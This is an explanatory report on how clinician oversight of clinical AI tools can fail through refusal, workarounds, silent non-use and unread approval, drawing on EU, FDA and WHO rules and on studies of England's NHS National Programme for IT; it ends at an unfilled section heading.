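# Clinician workarounds and rejection as a failure of AI oversight in health systems

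## What clinician oversight of AI requires and how it can fail

In clinician oversight, a clinician checks an AI tool's output and can reject, correct or stop it before it affects a patient's care. Policy papers usually call this "clinician in the loop" or "human in the loop". Hospitals and general practices use AI to read scans, estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, and draft notes and letters. Health systems and regulators count on clinicians to catch the errors, but whether they do needs to be tested. Health service staff have long refused, bypassed or quietly ignored computer systems their employers bought, and much of this happened before AI was introduced.

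*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in The BMJ, describes a case of clinician oversight in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the output, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy. If the tool was right, overriding it delays the patient's cancer treatment, and the endocrinologist may be liable.

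The encounter is hypothetical, but the clinical background is well established. Fewer than 10% of thyroid nodules are malignant, and most of those are small, slow-growing cancers that rarely affect survival, according to the joint consensus statement *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules* (Moorthy, 2026). When so few nodules are cancers, even a good tool raises many false alarms. In an invented example, a tool assesses 1,000 nodules, 100 of them malignant, and flags 90% of the malignant ones and 20% of the benign ones. It flags 90 cancers and 180 benign nodules, so its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is one in three.

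An override is a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert or recommendation and do something else. With these figures, an endocrinologist who overrode every flag would be right two times in three but dismiss 90 cancers. A high override rate alone is therefore poor evidence that oversight is working or failing.

### The steps of oversight

To stop an AI error, a clinician has to see the output, check it against what is known about the patient, recognise that it is wrong, and reject, correct or stop it. Because each step depends on the one before, clinicians cannot stop a larger share of errors than the share of faulty outputs they look at.

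Each step has its own requirements. The output has to appear where the clinician is working, while the decision is still open. Evaluating it takes time and an independent source of information. The endocrinologist has such a source because a specialist can read the ultrasound image on the screen without the tool. A family doctor checking an AI-written summary of a long medical record has to open the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. To recognise an error, the clinician needs expertise and some idea of how the tool tends to go wrong. Acting on it takes authority and a way to reject the output that is not too burdensome. The endocrinologist in the BMJ case gets through the first three steps without trouble, and the difficulty comes in acting on the error.

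AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer, and identifies several psychological tendencies that make reviewing hard. People monitor a system less closely when it is highly reliable, so they may not be attentive enough to catch its rare errors. They also check an output less carefully when it agrees with what they already suspect. Clinicians who rely on ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation and writes the note, may remember less about the patient than if they had written it themselves. This could make the note harder to check, since the clinician's memory of the consultation is often the main thing to check it against. Hospitals often introduce AI to reduce workload, and AHRQ observes that clinicians may achieve that reduction by reviewing less carefully.

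Automation bias is the usual name for over-reliance on a machine. A narrower definition, which is easier to test, is accepting a machine's output when available evidence shows it is wrong. The opposite is under-reliance, or giving an output less weight than its accuracy warrants. In both cases the clinician misjudges the output. Often, though, nobody judges it at all, and the table sets out four ways this happens.

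| Behaviour | What staff do | Where oversight breaks | What managers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Staff or their organisations decline a system and say so | Before the first step, since there is no output to see | The refusal, often with reasons |
| Workaround | Staff get work done by informally departing from the way a system was meant to be used | Any step, depending on what the departure skips | Often nothing, because the records can look normal |
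| Silent non-use | Staff have a system available but do not open it or act on it, and report nothing | Seeing the output, or acting on it | Low usage, if anyone collects the figures |
| Unread approval | A clinician signs or accepts an output without examining it | Evaluation, and with it recognition | A signature that looks like any other |

In the thyroid clinic, a department that votes against installing the tool has refused it openly. An endocrinologist who leaves its panel closed all year is a silent non-user, and one who clicks "agree" under every suggested classification just to close the report is giving unread approval. Workarounds are harder to classify because they can damage or restore oversight, depending on which step they remove or repair. A doctor who signs off a colleague's AI drafts under a shared login removes the check on those drafts. But when the software sends alerts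 to a ward the patient has left, a nurse who telephones the right ward is repairing oversight.

A clinician may approve an AI draft without reading it, or may read it and trust it too readily, which is called automation bias. In both cases, the record shows an accepted output with the clinician's name on it. The remedies differ, because more time may help a clinician who did not read the draft but will do less for one who read it and found it convincing.

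Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts after exposure to many that were not useful. It can lead a careful reviewer to stop using a tool without telling anyone, or to approve its outputs without reading them. Unapproved AI use, also called shadow AI, is staff use of AI tools that their employer has not assessed or authorised. A clinician may carefully check every output of such a tool, but the employer cannot support those checks or find out whether they happen.

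### Advisory and default-acting AI

Many of these tools reach clinicians through the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which staff record and read patients' notes, prescriptions and test results. An alert is a message that the software displays when some condition holds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) includes the example of a flag for low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. Some alerts block the screen until the clinician responds, and others appear in a margin. A risk score is a number that estimates the likelihood of an event such as a heart attack or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A hospital can display the score for staff to consult or set a threshold above which it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients in danger but also produces more false alarms.

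The effect of an unchecked AI output depends on whether the AI is advisory or default-acting. Advisory AI, such as a sepsis score in a column of the EHR, changes nothing unless a clinician acts. The output of default-acting AI takes effect unless a clinician stops it, or after a routine sign-off. Examples include a drafted reply that goes to the patient with one click and a generated note that enters the record when signed.

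AHRQ treats the clinician as the final filter for flagged radiographs, sepsis warnings and drafted patient messages alike, but the consequences of neglect differ. Silently ignoring advisory AI mostly wastes its potential benefit. If staff ignore a sepsis score, for example, the patient receives the care that the ward would have given anyway. Approving the output of default-acting AI without reading it is a safety problem, because if a doctor signs a drafted message that contains a wrong dose, the wrong dose goes to the patient.

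Ignoring advisory AI leaves ordinary care in place only if that care hasn't been cut back. A ward that has reduced its observation rounds because software is monitoring the patients has less to fall back on. Staff can also rely on the absence of an alert and fail to act because none came. FDA counts this as a form of automation bias, along with following incorrect advice.

The other qualification is that disagreeing with an advisory tool can burden the clinician. The thyroid tool is designed to be advisory, since a biopsy happens only if the endocrinologist orders one. But according to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, a clinician who overrides the tool takes on extra documentation and the liability for a late diagnosis. In a clinic like that, ordering the biopsy is easier than declining it, so the tool works more like default-acting AI than its design suggests.

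### What the rules ask of clinicians

The FDA, European Union and World Health Organization (WHO) texts on AI mostly address someone other than the clinician. They are also looser than Toro-Tobon and colleagues' account, which says all three recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before implementation.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, the companies that supply such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do the overseeing must be in a position to:

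- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

This list covers every step of oversight, but only as things the overseer must be able to do. Article 14 does not oblige a clinician to examine any particular output. It does impose such a duty for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

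The European Commission's *Article 26* covers "deployers", the organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals and practices in health care. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The requirement to provide support could turn out to be the most demanding. A hospital that gives a radiologist no time for checking has arguably not met it, though the article sets no minimum for time or staffing.

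None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed both articles to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the vast majority of AI devices count as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them before sale; some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not.

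The European Parliament and Council exempted AI systems already on the market or in service on the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A thyroid tool that a private clinic bought in 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely if its design never changed significantly.

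The 2028 date may not hold for medical devices either. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising device law so that the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to Taylor Wessing. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, objected to removing devices from the Act in this way in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Some of those companies are paid to assess devices. The European Parliament is due to vote on the device reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

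In the United States, clinician review enters the rules as a condition for lighter regulation. The current FDA guidance, dated 29 January 2026, is non-binding and addresses developers. It interprets a statute that exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if the software meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
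3. It supports or recommends, and does not direct.
4. It enables the health professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The agency recommends that developers meet the review criterion by describing in plain language which data the software uses, how they built and validated the algorithm, and what information about the patient is missing. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendations. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. A score for future cardiovascular risk can avoid enforcement, but the same score for the next 24 hours cannot. The thyroid tool is a device because it analyses an image, not because its use is time-sensitive.

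Here the regulator in effect concedes that clinician review is not a dependable safeguard when time is short. But the criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a developer can satisfy it even if no clinician ever opens the explanation. The classification also does not settle what happens in hospitals, since Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe the risk scores in emergency departments as often locally developed and unregulated.

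WHO's guidance on AI for health is advisory and sets out principles. The first principle in the 2021 guidance is the protection of human autonomy, which means that humans "should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions", as reproduced by the Asian Development Bank (ADB). According to a passage quoted in Diplomatic Courier's *WHO issues guidelines for ethical AI in health sector*, this could include deciding whether to use AI for a particular decision and varying the level of human discretion. That wording leaves room for lighter review in some uses. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) covers large multi-modal models, which are generative systems that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. It warns that automation bias could lead professionals to overlook errors or delegate decisions improperly, according to CGTN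 Africa's *WHO issues AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*.

Regulators have provided for people who can oversee AI but have mostly not specified how to tell whether they actually do. This gap leads some critics, in the Lancet paper *Who's really in the loop?*, to call the safeguard symbolic.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers and auditors have used several methods to find out what staff do with clinical software, and each detects some failures better than others. Official inquiries examined the National Programme for IT (NPfIT), launched in 2002 to install centrally bought record systems across the NHS in England. Such inquiries are good at finding open refusal, because an organisation that declines a system leaves letters and minutes, but they reveal little about what happens on wards. Observers who follow nurses and doctors through a shift can watch a workaround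 happen and ask why, but they reach few sites, and staff may behave differently when watched.

Logs can record every alert in a hospital for years, along with the clinician's response and how long it took. They do not show whether the clinician read the alert, and a reviewer has to check the patient's notes to learn whether an override was right. Trials that give an alert to some clinicians or patients and withhold it from others can establish whether the alert changes care, but when it doesn't, they often can't establish why.

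Error recognition is the hardest step to study in a working hospital because often nobody knows which outputs were wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors, but the conditions are artificial. Participants know they are in a study, have no patients waiting, and may see far more errors in an hour than in a month of practice. Surveys and interviews can reveal behaviour that employers have no record of, such as unapproved AI use, but they depend on memory, candour and who chooses to reply.

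Much of the evidence from inquiries, observation and logs concerns record systems and rule-based alerts that came before current AI tools. Some of it should apply fairly directly to AI tools, because a doctor who dismisses a drug warning and a doctor who dismisses a sepsis score are doing much the same thing. Checking a fluent, machine-written account of one's own consultation is a newer task with no close equivalent in the older systems.

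## What the official inquiries into the NHS National Programme for IT found about staff

The National Programme for IT (NPfIT) was the Department of Health's attempt to give every NHS patient in England an electronic record that staff could open wherever the patient sought care. Ministers launched the programme in June 2002, and in September 2011 the government announced that it would dismantle it. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, published its main reports on the programme in 2006, 2008 and 2011. The Public Accounts Committee, whose MPs question officials about the auditors' findings, reported in 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2013. Both bodies recorded discontent among clinicians, but many of the problems they found arose before most clinicians had any new software to reject.

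### Who chose the software

The programme centred on two kinds of patient record. A detailed record would hold a patient's full history for the GP and local hospitals, and a summary record would make key facts such as allergies available across England. The department also bought a broadband network, an email service, electronic prescriptions, online appointment booking and, from 2004, digital storage for X-rays.

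NHS organisations had previously bought their own systems. This left the service with thousands of systems and configurations, few of which could share information, according to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2006). One Oxfordshire hospital had seven systems for pathology alone. The department considered local buying poor value and believed that only central purchasing could produce an integrated service. It set up a unit under Richard Granger, Director General for NHS IT, and in 2005 the unit became the agency NHS Connecting for Health. The unit divided England into five areas and signed ten-year contracts with Accenture for two of them and with BT, CSC and Fujitsu for one each. Each company chose the software for its area, within a national specification. The unit awarded all the main contracts between February 2003 and February 2004.

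Hospitals therefore had little say over what they would receive. The contracts were based on every trust, the NHS body that runs a group of hospitals or other services, eventually taking the new system. The department could order most trusts to take it, but not the more independent foundation trusts, according to the UK Parliament's *IT in the NHS report* (2009). If a trust declined, the department could still owe the supplier money. The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2008) reported that such payments had reached £36.1 million by March 2008, though £29.1 million of that would come off later bills if the installations went ahead. Trust boards decided when to install, so a board that disliked the system could delay it.

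### From contracts to dismantling

The original plan was to install detailed records systems in every trust by the end of 2007 and complete them by 2010, according to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). The software came late almost everywhere. Fujitsu replaced its software supplier in April 2005 and fell about 18 months behind. Accenture announced a $450 million provision for expected losses, and CSC took over its areas. In May 2008 the department ended Fujitsu's contract after the two sides failed to agree new terms, which left two of the original four companies.

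CSC's areas, the North, Midlands and East, were waiting for a product called Lorenzo. Its maker, iSOFT, had said it was available from early 2004. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2007), the government's reply to the committee's first report, the department expected it during 2008. At the end of 2008, Lorenzo was still not live throughout any acute trust, the kind that runs general hospitals.

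Hospitals in these areas that urgently needed new software got an older iSOFT product. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee noted in the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twentieth Report* (2007) that it offered no care record functions beyond what the hospitals already had. In 2009 the department gave up replacing systems wholesale and let hospitals build on what they had. In 2011 the committee concluded that a one-size-fits-all system had proved "unworkable" (UK Parliament, *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS*).

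| Report | Expected total cost | Care records | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, 2006 | £12.4bn | Pilot of the national clinical record due late 2006, originally December 2004 | No proof that financial benefits would exceed the cost |
| Public Accounts Committee and HM Treasury, 2007 | £6.2bn to £20bn, depending on the estimate | 18 hospital administration systems installed, against 151 planned by April 2007 | Significant clinical benefits unlikely within the contract period |
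| National Audit Office, 2008 | £12.7bn | 34 systems across 169 acute trusts; completion four years late | £208m saved by March 2007, over 90% of it from the broadband network |
| UK Parliament on the committee's 2009 report | £12.7bn | New systems in 133 of 380 trusts; even 2014–15 in doubt | Clinical functions that might convince staff still to come |
| National Audit Office, 2011 | £11.4bn, of which £6.4bn spent | 19 of 122 contracted acute systems delivered | Outside the scope of the audit |
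| UK Parliament on the committee's 2011 report | £11.4bn | No longer a universal system | None demonstrated for £2.7bn spent on care records |

The hospital counts for 2008 and 2011 are not directly comparable, because the 34 systems in 2008 included 21 interim ones in the North, Midlands and East, which the auditors left out of their 2011 figure. The 2011 report also gives inconsistent figures for acute systems delivered in that region, with four in its table and ten in its text.

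The lower cost forecast in 2011 was not a sign of good value. In London the department roughly halved the number of hospital systems and dropped GP practices and the ambulance service, but the £1,021 million contract fell by only £73 million. The committee found that BT was receiving £9 million per site for systems that NHS organisations outside the programme had bought for under £2 million.

The programme's separate parts continued to cost money after it was dismantled. About £2.5 billion, or 26% of total costs, would be incurred after March 2012, according to the auditors' review in WiredGov's *Review of the final benefits statement for programmes previously managed*. In its 2013 report, the Public Accounts Committee expected the final bill to exceed the Department of Health's estimate of £10 billion, which left out further Lorenzo costs and large legal bills, as Digital Health reported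 in *PAC doubts DH can deliver paperless NHS* (2013). The department valued the benefits up to March 2012 at £3.7 billion, about half of what it had spent by then, according to National Health Executive's *NPfIT among worst contracting fiascos in history and costs still rising*.

### Did the department consult clinicians?

The auditors' 2006 account of the consultation is fairly favourable. The NHS published a draft specification in July 2002 and received about 190 responses from suppliers, clinicians, IT departments and others. About 400 clinicians, information officers and IT managers then helped to refine it, and NHS staff helped to evaluate the competing bids. But the department decided to finish most of the buying before trying to engage staff more widely, because it feared raising expectations it might not meet and was short of people to do the work. Wider engagement began at the end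 of 2003, when the department had signed or was about to sign the main contracts.

Two doctors who had worked on the programme gave the committee a much harsher account in June 2006. Peter Hutton, an anaesthetist, had resigned as chair of the programme's clinical advisory board in 2004. He told MPs that a senior person had called the consultation a sham, according to Digital Health's *CfH accused of ‘sham’ on clinical consultation* (2006). Hutton had also phoned ten clinicians picked at random from a list of those Granger said the programme had consulted. None remembered having any meaningful input, according to The Register's *NHS IT charade re-played* (2006). The other doctor, Anthony Nowlan, said the team had put the specification together at "breakneck speed".

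Richard Bacon, a committee member and persistent critic of the programme, said in a 2011 speech that Granger regarded much of what medical staff asked for as special pleading against necessary standardisation (Parallel Parliament, *Information Technology (NHS)*, 2011). He added that bidders received a 500-page draft in May 2003 and had five weeks to respond.

The argument could not be settled from the surviving records, because QinetiQ, a company the auditors hired to review the programme's management, found no record of who had suggested which items in the specification. Connecting for Health replied that much of the document came out of workshops and that it had lacked the resources to record who contributed what. Ten telephone calls are a small sample, and the people called may have forgotten meetings. But a list of 400 participants is weak evidence that they influenced the specification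 if nobody can identify a requirement that one of them changed.

The department maintained in 2007 that large numbers of clinicians had helped with the original specification, but said trusts found it hard to release them for long enough to work continuously with suppliers. MPs had asked for the Chief Medical Officer to review whether the specification met clinicians' needs, and the department declined, citing the improvements it had already made. The committee concluded in 2011 that earlier consultation with health professionals could have avoided some of the pitfalls and waste.

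### What staff said they thought

The inquiries relied mainly on opinion surveys for their evidence about staff. In mid-2005, Ipsos MORI interviewed about 1,200 people in six staff groups for Connecting for Health. Most liked what the programme was trying to achieve, but opinions of its record so far were less favourable. 12% of nurses and 32% of doctors viewed that record unfavourably, commonly because the programme was moving slowly and missing deadlines. Three in ten respondents knew nothing about the programme.

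A survey by Medix, a company that pays doctors to answer questionnaires, found that 26% of GPs and 45% of other doctors were enthusiastic about the programme in the winter of 2005–06, down from 56% and 75% two years earlier. But 59% of GPs and 66% of the others still expected it to improve care in the longer term. Connecting for Health urged caution because Medix's respondents had chosen to subscribe. That is a fair objection to the percentages but a weaker one to the fall, unless the kind of doctor who subscribed had also changed.

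The next staff survey the auditors cited, from May 2007, was more encouraging for the department. Most staff thought the systems would improve care, including 67% of nurses and 62% of doctors. In every staff group except information managers, fewer than 30% had had a chance to shape decisions about the systems, but most staff did not think they had much to contribute to planning them. That answer is evidence against the idea that exclusion from planning was the main grievance of ordinary staff.

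When the committee published its 2009 report, its chairman, Edward Leigh, said that "many NHS staff remain unenthusiastic" despite efforts to win them over. He also said that essential systems were late or, once installed, fell short of what clinical staff expected. The committee had taken its evidence from the department and Fujitsu, so the remark about staff is a judgement by MPs rather than a measurement of clinicians' views that year.

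By 2011 the auditors were no longer seeking the views of NHS staff on the programme or its systems, and they stated this in their report. The last full audit before the programme was dismantled therefore does not show whether staff opinion had improved as more hospitals began using the systems.

### Staff resistance and the other causes

In 2007 the committee concluded that the department had "failed to carry an important body of clinical opinion with it". It also thought serious faults in the installed systems were probably adding to clinicians' resistance. Some trusts had reported missing patient records and long shutdowns, and the consequences included breaches of waiting-time limits and significant delays in vaccinating children. Clinicians could resist software with these faults without being hostile to technology.

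The Commons Health Committee, a separate group of MPs, found that delays to the detailed records had "caused clinicians and managers to lose confidence in the programme", according to Digital Health. In 2008, the auditors found that the limited clinical functions available so far had made it harder to engage hospital staff. They also heard that many staff had come to prefer the new system to the old one, while others were still dissatisfied, for instance because nobody had dealt with the problems they had raised.

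Several causes of the programme's problems had little to do with how clinicians behaved. The contracts set dates only for the first phase of the care records service, because at signing there was no engineering basis for dating the rest. The department also kept changing the plans. It added digital X-rays and a system for calculating GPs' performance payments, expanded the booking service and changed the order in which suppliers were to deliver functions. The NHS also went through repeated reorganisations in the same years.

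The contracts also led to disputes. Fujitsu wanted more money for what it called new requirements, but the department said most of them were repairs needed to make the product fit for purpose. Each side blamed the other for the delay. The auditors reported both positions without taking a side.

Poor consultation may still lie behind some of these apparently technical failures. In 2009 the department attributed the delays partly to suppliers having to customise the software for individual NHS organisations more than it had expected. Hospitals differed so much that a system built for one had to be adapted before it could go into the next. Working with users earlier and more closely might have revealed this before the contracts fixed the prices and timetable. If so, some of the delay and extra cost recorded in the audits came from leaving clinicians out, even without any refusal by staff.

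The clearest open refusal in these reports came from GPs. The companies originally offered a choice of two systems, which would have forced most practices to replace working software. GPs objected. They had organisations to speak for them, and their contract gave them a legal right to choose. In March 2006 the department announced a scheme that would let many of them keep their existing suppliers.

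Some hospital trusts also held back. In 2008 the auditors noted that certain trusts still doubted the benefits of the new systems over their existing ones and worried about disruption. The £36.1 million in payments to suppliers partly reflects such decisions, but it is a poor measure of them because it covers both trusts that had declined and trusts that might still go ahead. Cross reported in *Benefits of £12bn IT programme in NHS are “unclear,” MPs say* (2007) that two former insiders alleged the programme had used "bullying tactics" on trusts and suppliers. If that is true, more trusts agreed to take a system than wanted one.

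### The department's defence and the parts that worked

Ministers and officials rejected much of this criticism. According to Health Estate Journal's *MPs voice concerns over IT progress*, the health minister Lord Hunt said when the 2007 report appeared that it relied on an audit that was a year out of date and that costs had not escalated. James Johnson, chairman of the British Medical Association, agreed that the programme had recently done more to involve doctors, but said many were still unconvinced that the system would be fit for purpose.

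The department also argued that some of the delay was deliberate, and that postponing the care records had allowed time to consult more widely and resolve questions of confidentiality. By 2009 it blamed delay mainly on extra functions and stressed that suppliers were paid only after successful delivery, as Digital Health reported in *PAC gives NPfIT six months to deliver CRS* (2009).

The payment terms protected public money at first. By March 2006 the department had spent £654 million on the main contracts, against an expected £1,448 million. But it also made advance payments, secured against bank credit or company assets, which had reached £639 million by December 2006. Paying on delivery protects a buyer from software that fails to arrive or to work, but not from working software that clinicians find of little use.

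Some parts of the programme succeeded. The broadband network reached 18,000 NHS sites two months early. The system for GPs' performance payments arrived on time and on budget, and every practice used it. By 2008 every acute trust had digital X-ray storage, which the auditors thought had brought hospitals the most tangible benefits so far. The department reported that several hospitals had cut the time to diagnosis from six days to a few hours.

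The same programme brought the X-ray system to many of the same hospitals. Its adoption suggests that staff would not reject whatever the centre bought, and that a system's usefulness mattered more to its reception than who had bought it. The comparison has limits, since storing and displaying images is a narrower task than replacing a whole hospital's records, and the benefits were visible at once. The X-ray project also had problems, including trusts' worries about the cost.

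In November 2020 the committee reviewed the department's later digital plans and found that the department and the NHS had "none" of the components essential to turning around a record of expensive, failed IT programmes, according to WiredGov's *DHSC and NHS need to move on from their track record* (2020). They had missed the 2018 target for a paperless NHS, then weakened it and moved it back by six years. In 2013 the committee had advised the department to balance standardisation against local ownership in the paperless NHS project.

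### What an audit can and cannot find

The inquiries are strongest on money and contracts, because auditors could demand documents and MPs could question the officials responsible. Even that record has gaps, however. In May 2011 suppliers gave the auditors figures that did not match those the department had provided a day earlier, and the department could not explain the difference before publication. Deliveries are also fairly easy to count once everyone agrees on what a delivered system is. Surveys and hearings recorded staff opinions, though with the weaknesses already described.

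The auditors could see little of how staff used the systems, and their site visits were unlikely to reveal workarounds such as a nurse keeping a private paper list. For the 2006 report they visited two sites that had received systems early, and in 2011 they visited three acute trusts. Their other evidence came largely from documents and from interviews with officials, suppliers and professional bodies.

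The reports' closest evidence of how staff behaved is their usage figures. By April 2006 the programme had registered 208,990 staff for the smartcards that gave access to its systems, and about 45,000 people used the central records service each day. The new email service had 167,946 registered users, of whom 80,183 were active. Gaps like these can indicate silent non-use, though some registered staff may have been waiting for their software or had no need to log in that day.

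A log-in count also doesn't show whether a doctor read the record and acted on it, or found it too slow and went back to the paper notes.

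## What researchers found in the hospitals and surgeries that received the national systems

University researchers studied several of the programme's systems in the hospitals, GP surgeries and out-of-hours centres that received them. They interviewed staff, sat in on consultations and, in one case, analysed a log of more than 400,000 patient encounters. Most of this fieldwork took place between 2007 and early 2011, and it covers both what staff did with the software and what they thought of it.

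### How often clinicians opened the Summary Care Record

The Summary Care Record contained a patient's current medication, allergies and bad reactions to drugs, copied from the GP record for staff treating the patient in an emergency or out of hours. Clinicians could easily not use it and say nothing, because they could carry on with the consultation as before without opening it.

In *Introduction of shared electronic records*, Greenhalgh, Stramer and colleagues (2008) studied four areas that adopted the record early. Many users had given up on it "until it works better", and users complained that it was clunky and connected badly with their other software. GP practices had to create and upload the records, while staff in emergency settings would see most of the benefit. The share of practices that did not take part ranged from 7% to 42% across the four areas. Some doubted the benefits or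 had ethical objections, and others had incompatible software, poor data or more urgent things to do.

In *Adoption and non-adoption of a shared electronic summary record in England* (2010), Greenhalgh, Stramer and colleagues analysed 416,325 encounters from August 2008 to January 2010 at out-of-hours and walk-in centres in three areas. Clinicians opened a Summary Care Record in 4% of encounters, and in 21% of those where the patient had one. Hospital staff across the same three areas opened fewer than 30 records a week.

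The gap between 4% and 21% exists because most patients had no record to open. Even in January 2010, only 24% to 35% of the patients seen had one, depending on the area. Some clinicians told the researchers they rarely looked because they did not expect to find anything. This habit also lowers the 21% figure, since clinicians who have stopped looking miss the records that do exist.

Among the 348 clinicians who saw at least ten patients with a record, the share of available records they opened ranged from 0 to 84%. Chance accounts for some of the zeros but not the whole range. A clinician who opens 21% of records on average will open none of ten about 9% of the time. Doctors and nurses did not differ overall, but clinicians who saw more patients in these centres opened the record more often. In one area, the clinician's identity explained about 15% of the variation in whether anyone opened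 the record. A model that combined the area, the patient's age and sex, and the date and time explained less than 4%, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

The researchers also watched 214 consultations to see why clinicians did not open the record. Often they had no use for it because the patient had a minor illness, wanted a certificate, or had brought their medicines along. In other consultations the clinician could not have opened it, because the connection was down, the computer had no card reader, or the clinician had forgotten a password or never received a working smartcard. Some clinicians could have opened the record but preferred not to, because they expected nothing useful, distrusted the data, or feared setting off an alert about possible unauthorised access.

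Greenhalgh and colleagues listed these reasons but did not publish a count for each, so the share of unopened records that clinicians were right to ignore is unknown. The 79% is an upper limit on how often staff failed to open a record they should have read, and the true figure could be much lower.

Two of the cases show how small details could determine whether a clinician opened a patient's record. In a busy emergency department, about 20 clinicians shared three computers. A senior doctor wanted to know whether a bleeding patient was taking blood thinners, so he hurried a junior colleague off one of the computers and logged in. He then remembered that he had not asked for the patient's consent, and used an emergency override rather than go back to the patient and lose his turn at the computer. The record did not contain the information. Elsewhere, a hospital pharmacist decided not to open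 the record of a confused patient who spoke little English. The patient had agreed but might not have understood the question, and a local rule allowed only doctors to use the override. A log would show that the doctor opened a record and the pharmacist did not, but it would not include their reasons.

Clinicians who did open the record treated it critically. Some records listed drugs that the patient had stopped taking or left out drugs from a hospital clinic. One record listed a reaction to penicillin in the early childhood of a patient born in 1932, but penicillin was not widely used in Britain until 1947. The researchers thought someone had probably miscoded a reaction to an older type of drug. They saw no such error cause harm or a risk of harm, because clinicians also questioned the patient, consulted other records and made their own observations. Clinician oversight worked as intended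 here, though the clinicians knew that someone was watching. It also depended on a second source of information, which an unconscious patient cannot provide.

The team saw no case in which the record clearly made care safer, or in which its absence made care unsafe. Clinicians who lacked the information tended to take extra precautions. But harm from medication errors is rare, so the team could easily have missed a real benefit in 214 consultations.

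### How central contracts limited what hospitals could change

Detailed hospital records were a much larger undertaking. In *Implementation and adoption of nationwide electronic health records in secondary care*, Sheikh, Cornford and colleagues (2011) followed 12 hospitals and specialist services for 30 months, up to February 2011. They conducted 431 interviews and observed for 590 hours. The hospitals were adopting one of three products: Lorenzo, Cerner Millennium (an American system), or RiO (a British system for mental health and community services). Interim results from five hospitals had already led the team to recommend more local decision-making.

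The hospitals had few of the powers a customer normally has. They did not control the budget, knew little about the terms of the contracts and could configure the software only as far as the contracts allowed. They also could not deal effectively with the company that wrote it. A hospital that found a fault in Lorenzo logged it, ranked it against other faults and reported it to the regional contractor, CSC, which then reported it to iSOFT, which developed the product in India. Some hospital project staff eventually travelled to Chennai to work with the developers in person.

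Deadlines also caused trouble. An IT specialist at one hospital said the contract fixed the milestones, so staff had to plan backwards from dates they would probably miss. Other interviewees thought the contracts emphasized delivering a product more than its quality or whether anyone could use it well.

Staff often found that the software reflected a simplified idea of their work. One clinician called it "a clumsy system" that seemed to suit a single practitioner with a list of booked appointments. When staff could not get the software changed, they worked around it. They found ways to "trick the system" when it required information they did not have or offered no suitable code, which could make the data less reliable later. When the screen froze, some printed a screenshot of the notes they had just typed and put it in the paper file. Most clinicians still took notes on paper while with the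 patient, sometimes on the backs of used sheets, and typed them up afterwards.

In the early phases, the main users were often administrative staff and allied health professionals, such as therapists, although planners had presented the systems as tools for clinicians. The researchers thought implementers were less likely to seek or act on these groups' concerns. One consultant psychiatrist estimated using RiO less than 10% of the time, because a junior doctor entered the information on the ward. That consultant's patients could therefore have complete electronic notes that the consultant had rarely opened.

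The systems brought some benefits. Staff could at last read each other's notes, and community mental health teams gained from sharing them. In most cases hospitals got the software to work better over time by adjusting the system or their own routines.

All 12 organisations were in the national programme, so the study cannot show how the same staff would have treated software their own hospital had chosen. Earlier work offers a rough comparison. Reeves, Fulop and colleagues, in *Evaluation of IT modernisation in the NHS*, studied four hospital trusts between 2004 and 2006, and none of the applications they examined officially complied with the programme. Two of the trusts had electronic systems for ordering tests. Managers and users at one considered their system a success, but the other trust's system was so poor that staff hardly used it. Bad software evidently went unused outside the national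 contracts too, although the contracts made it harder to fix.

The senior managers and clinicians whom Reeves and colleagues interviewed in 2006 supported the programme's goals but worried about how it was being run. They still did not know what it would cost their trusts or when the main systems would arrive.

### Workarounds at two mental health hospitals

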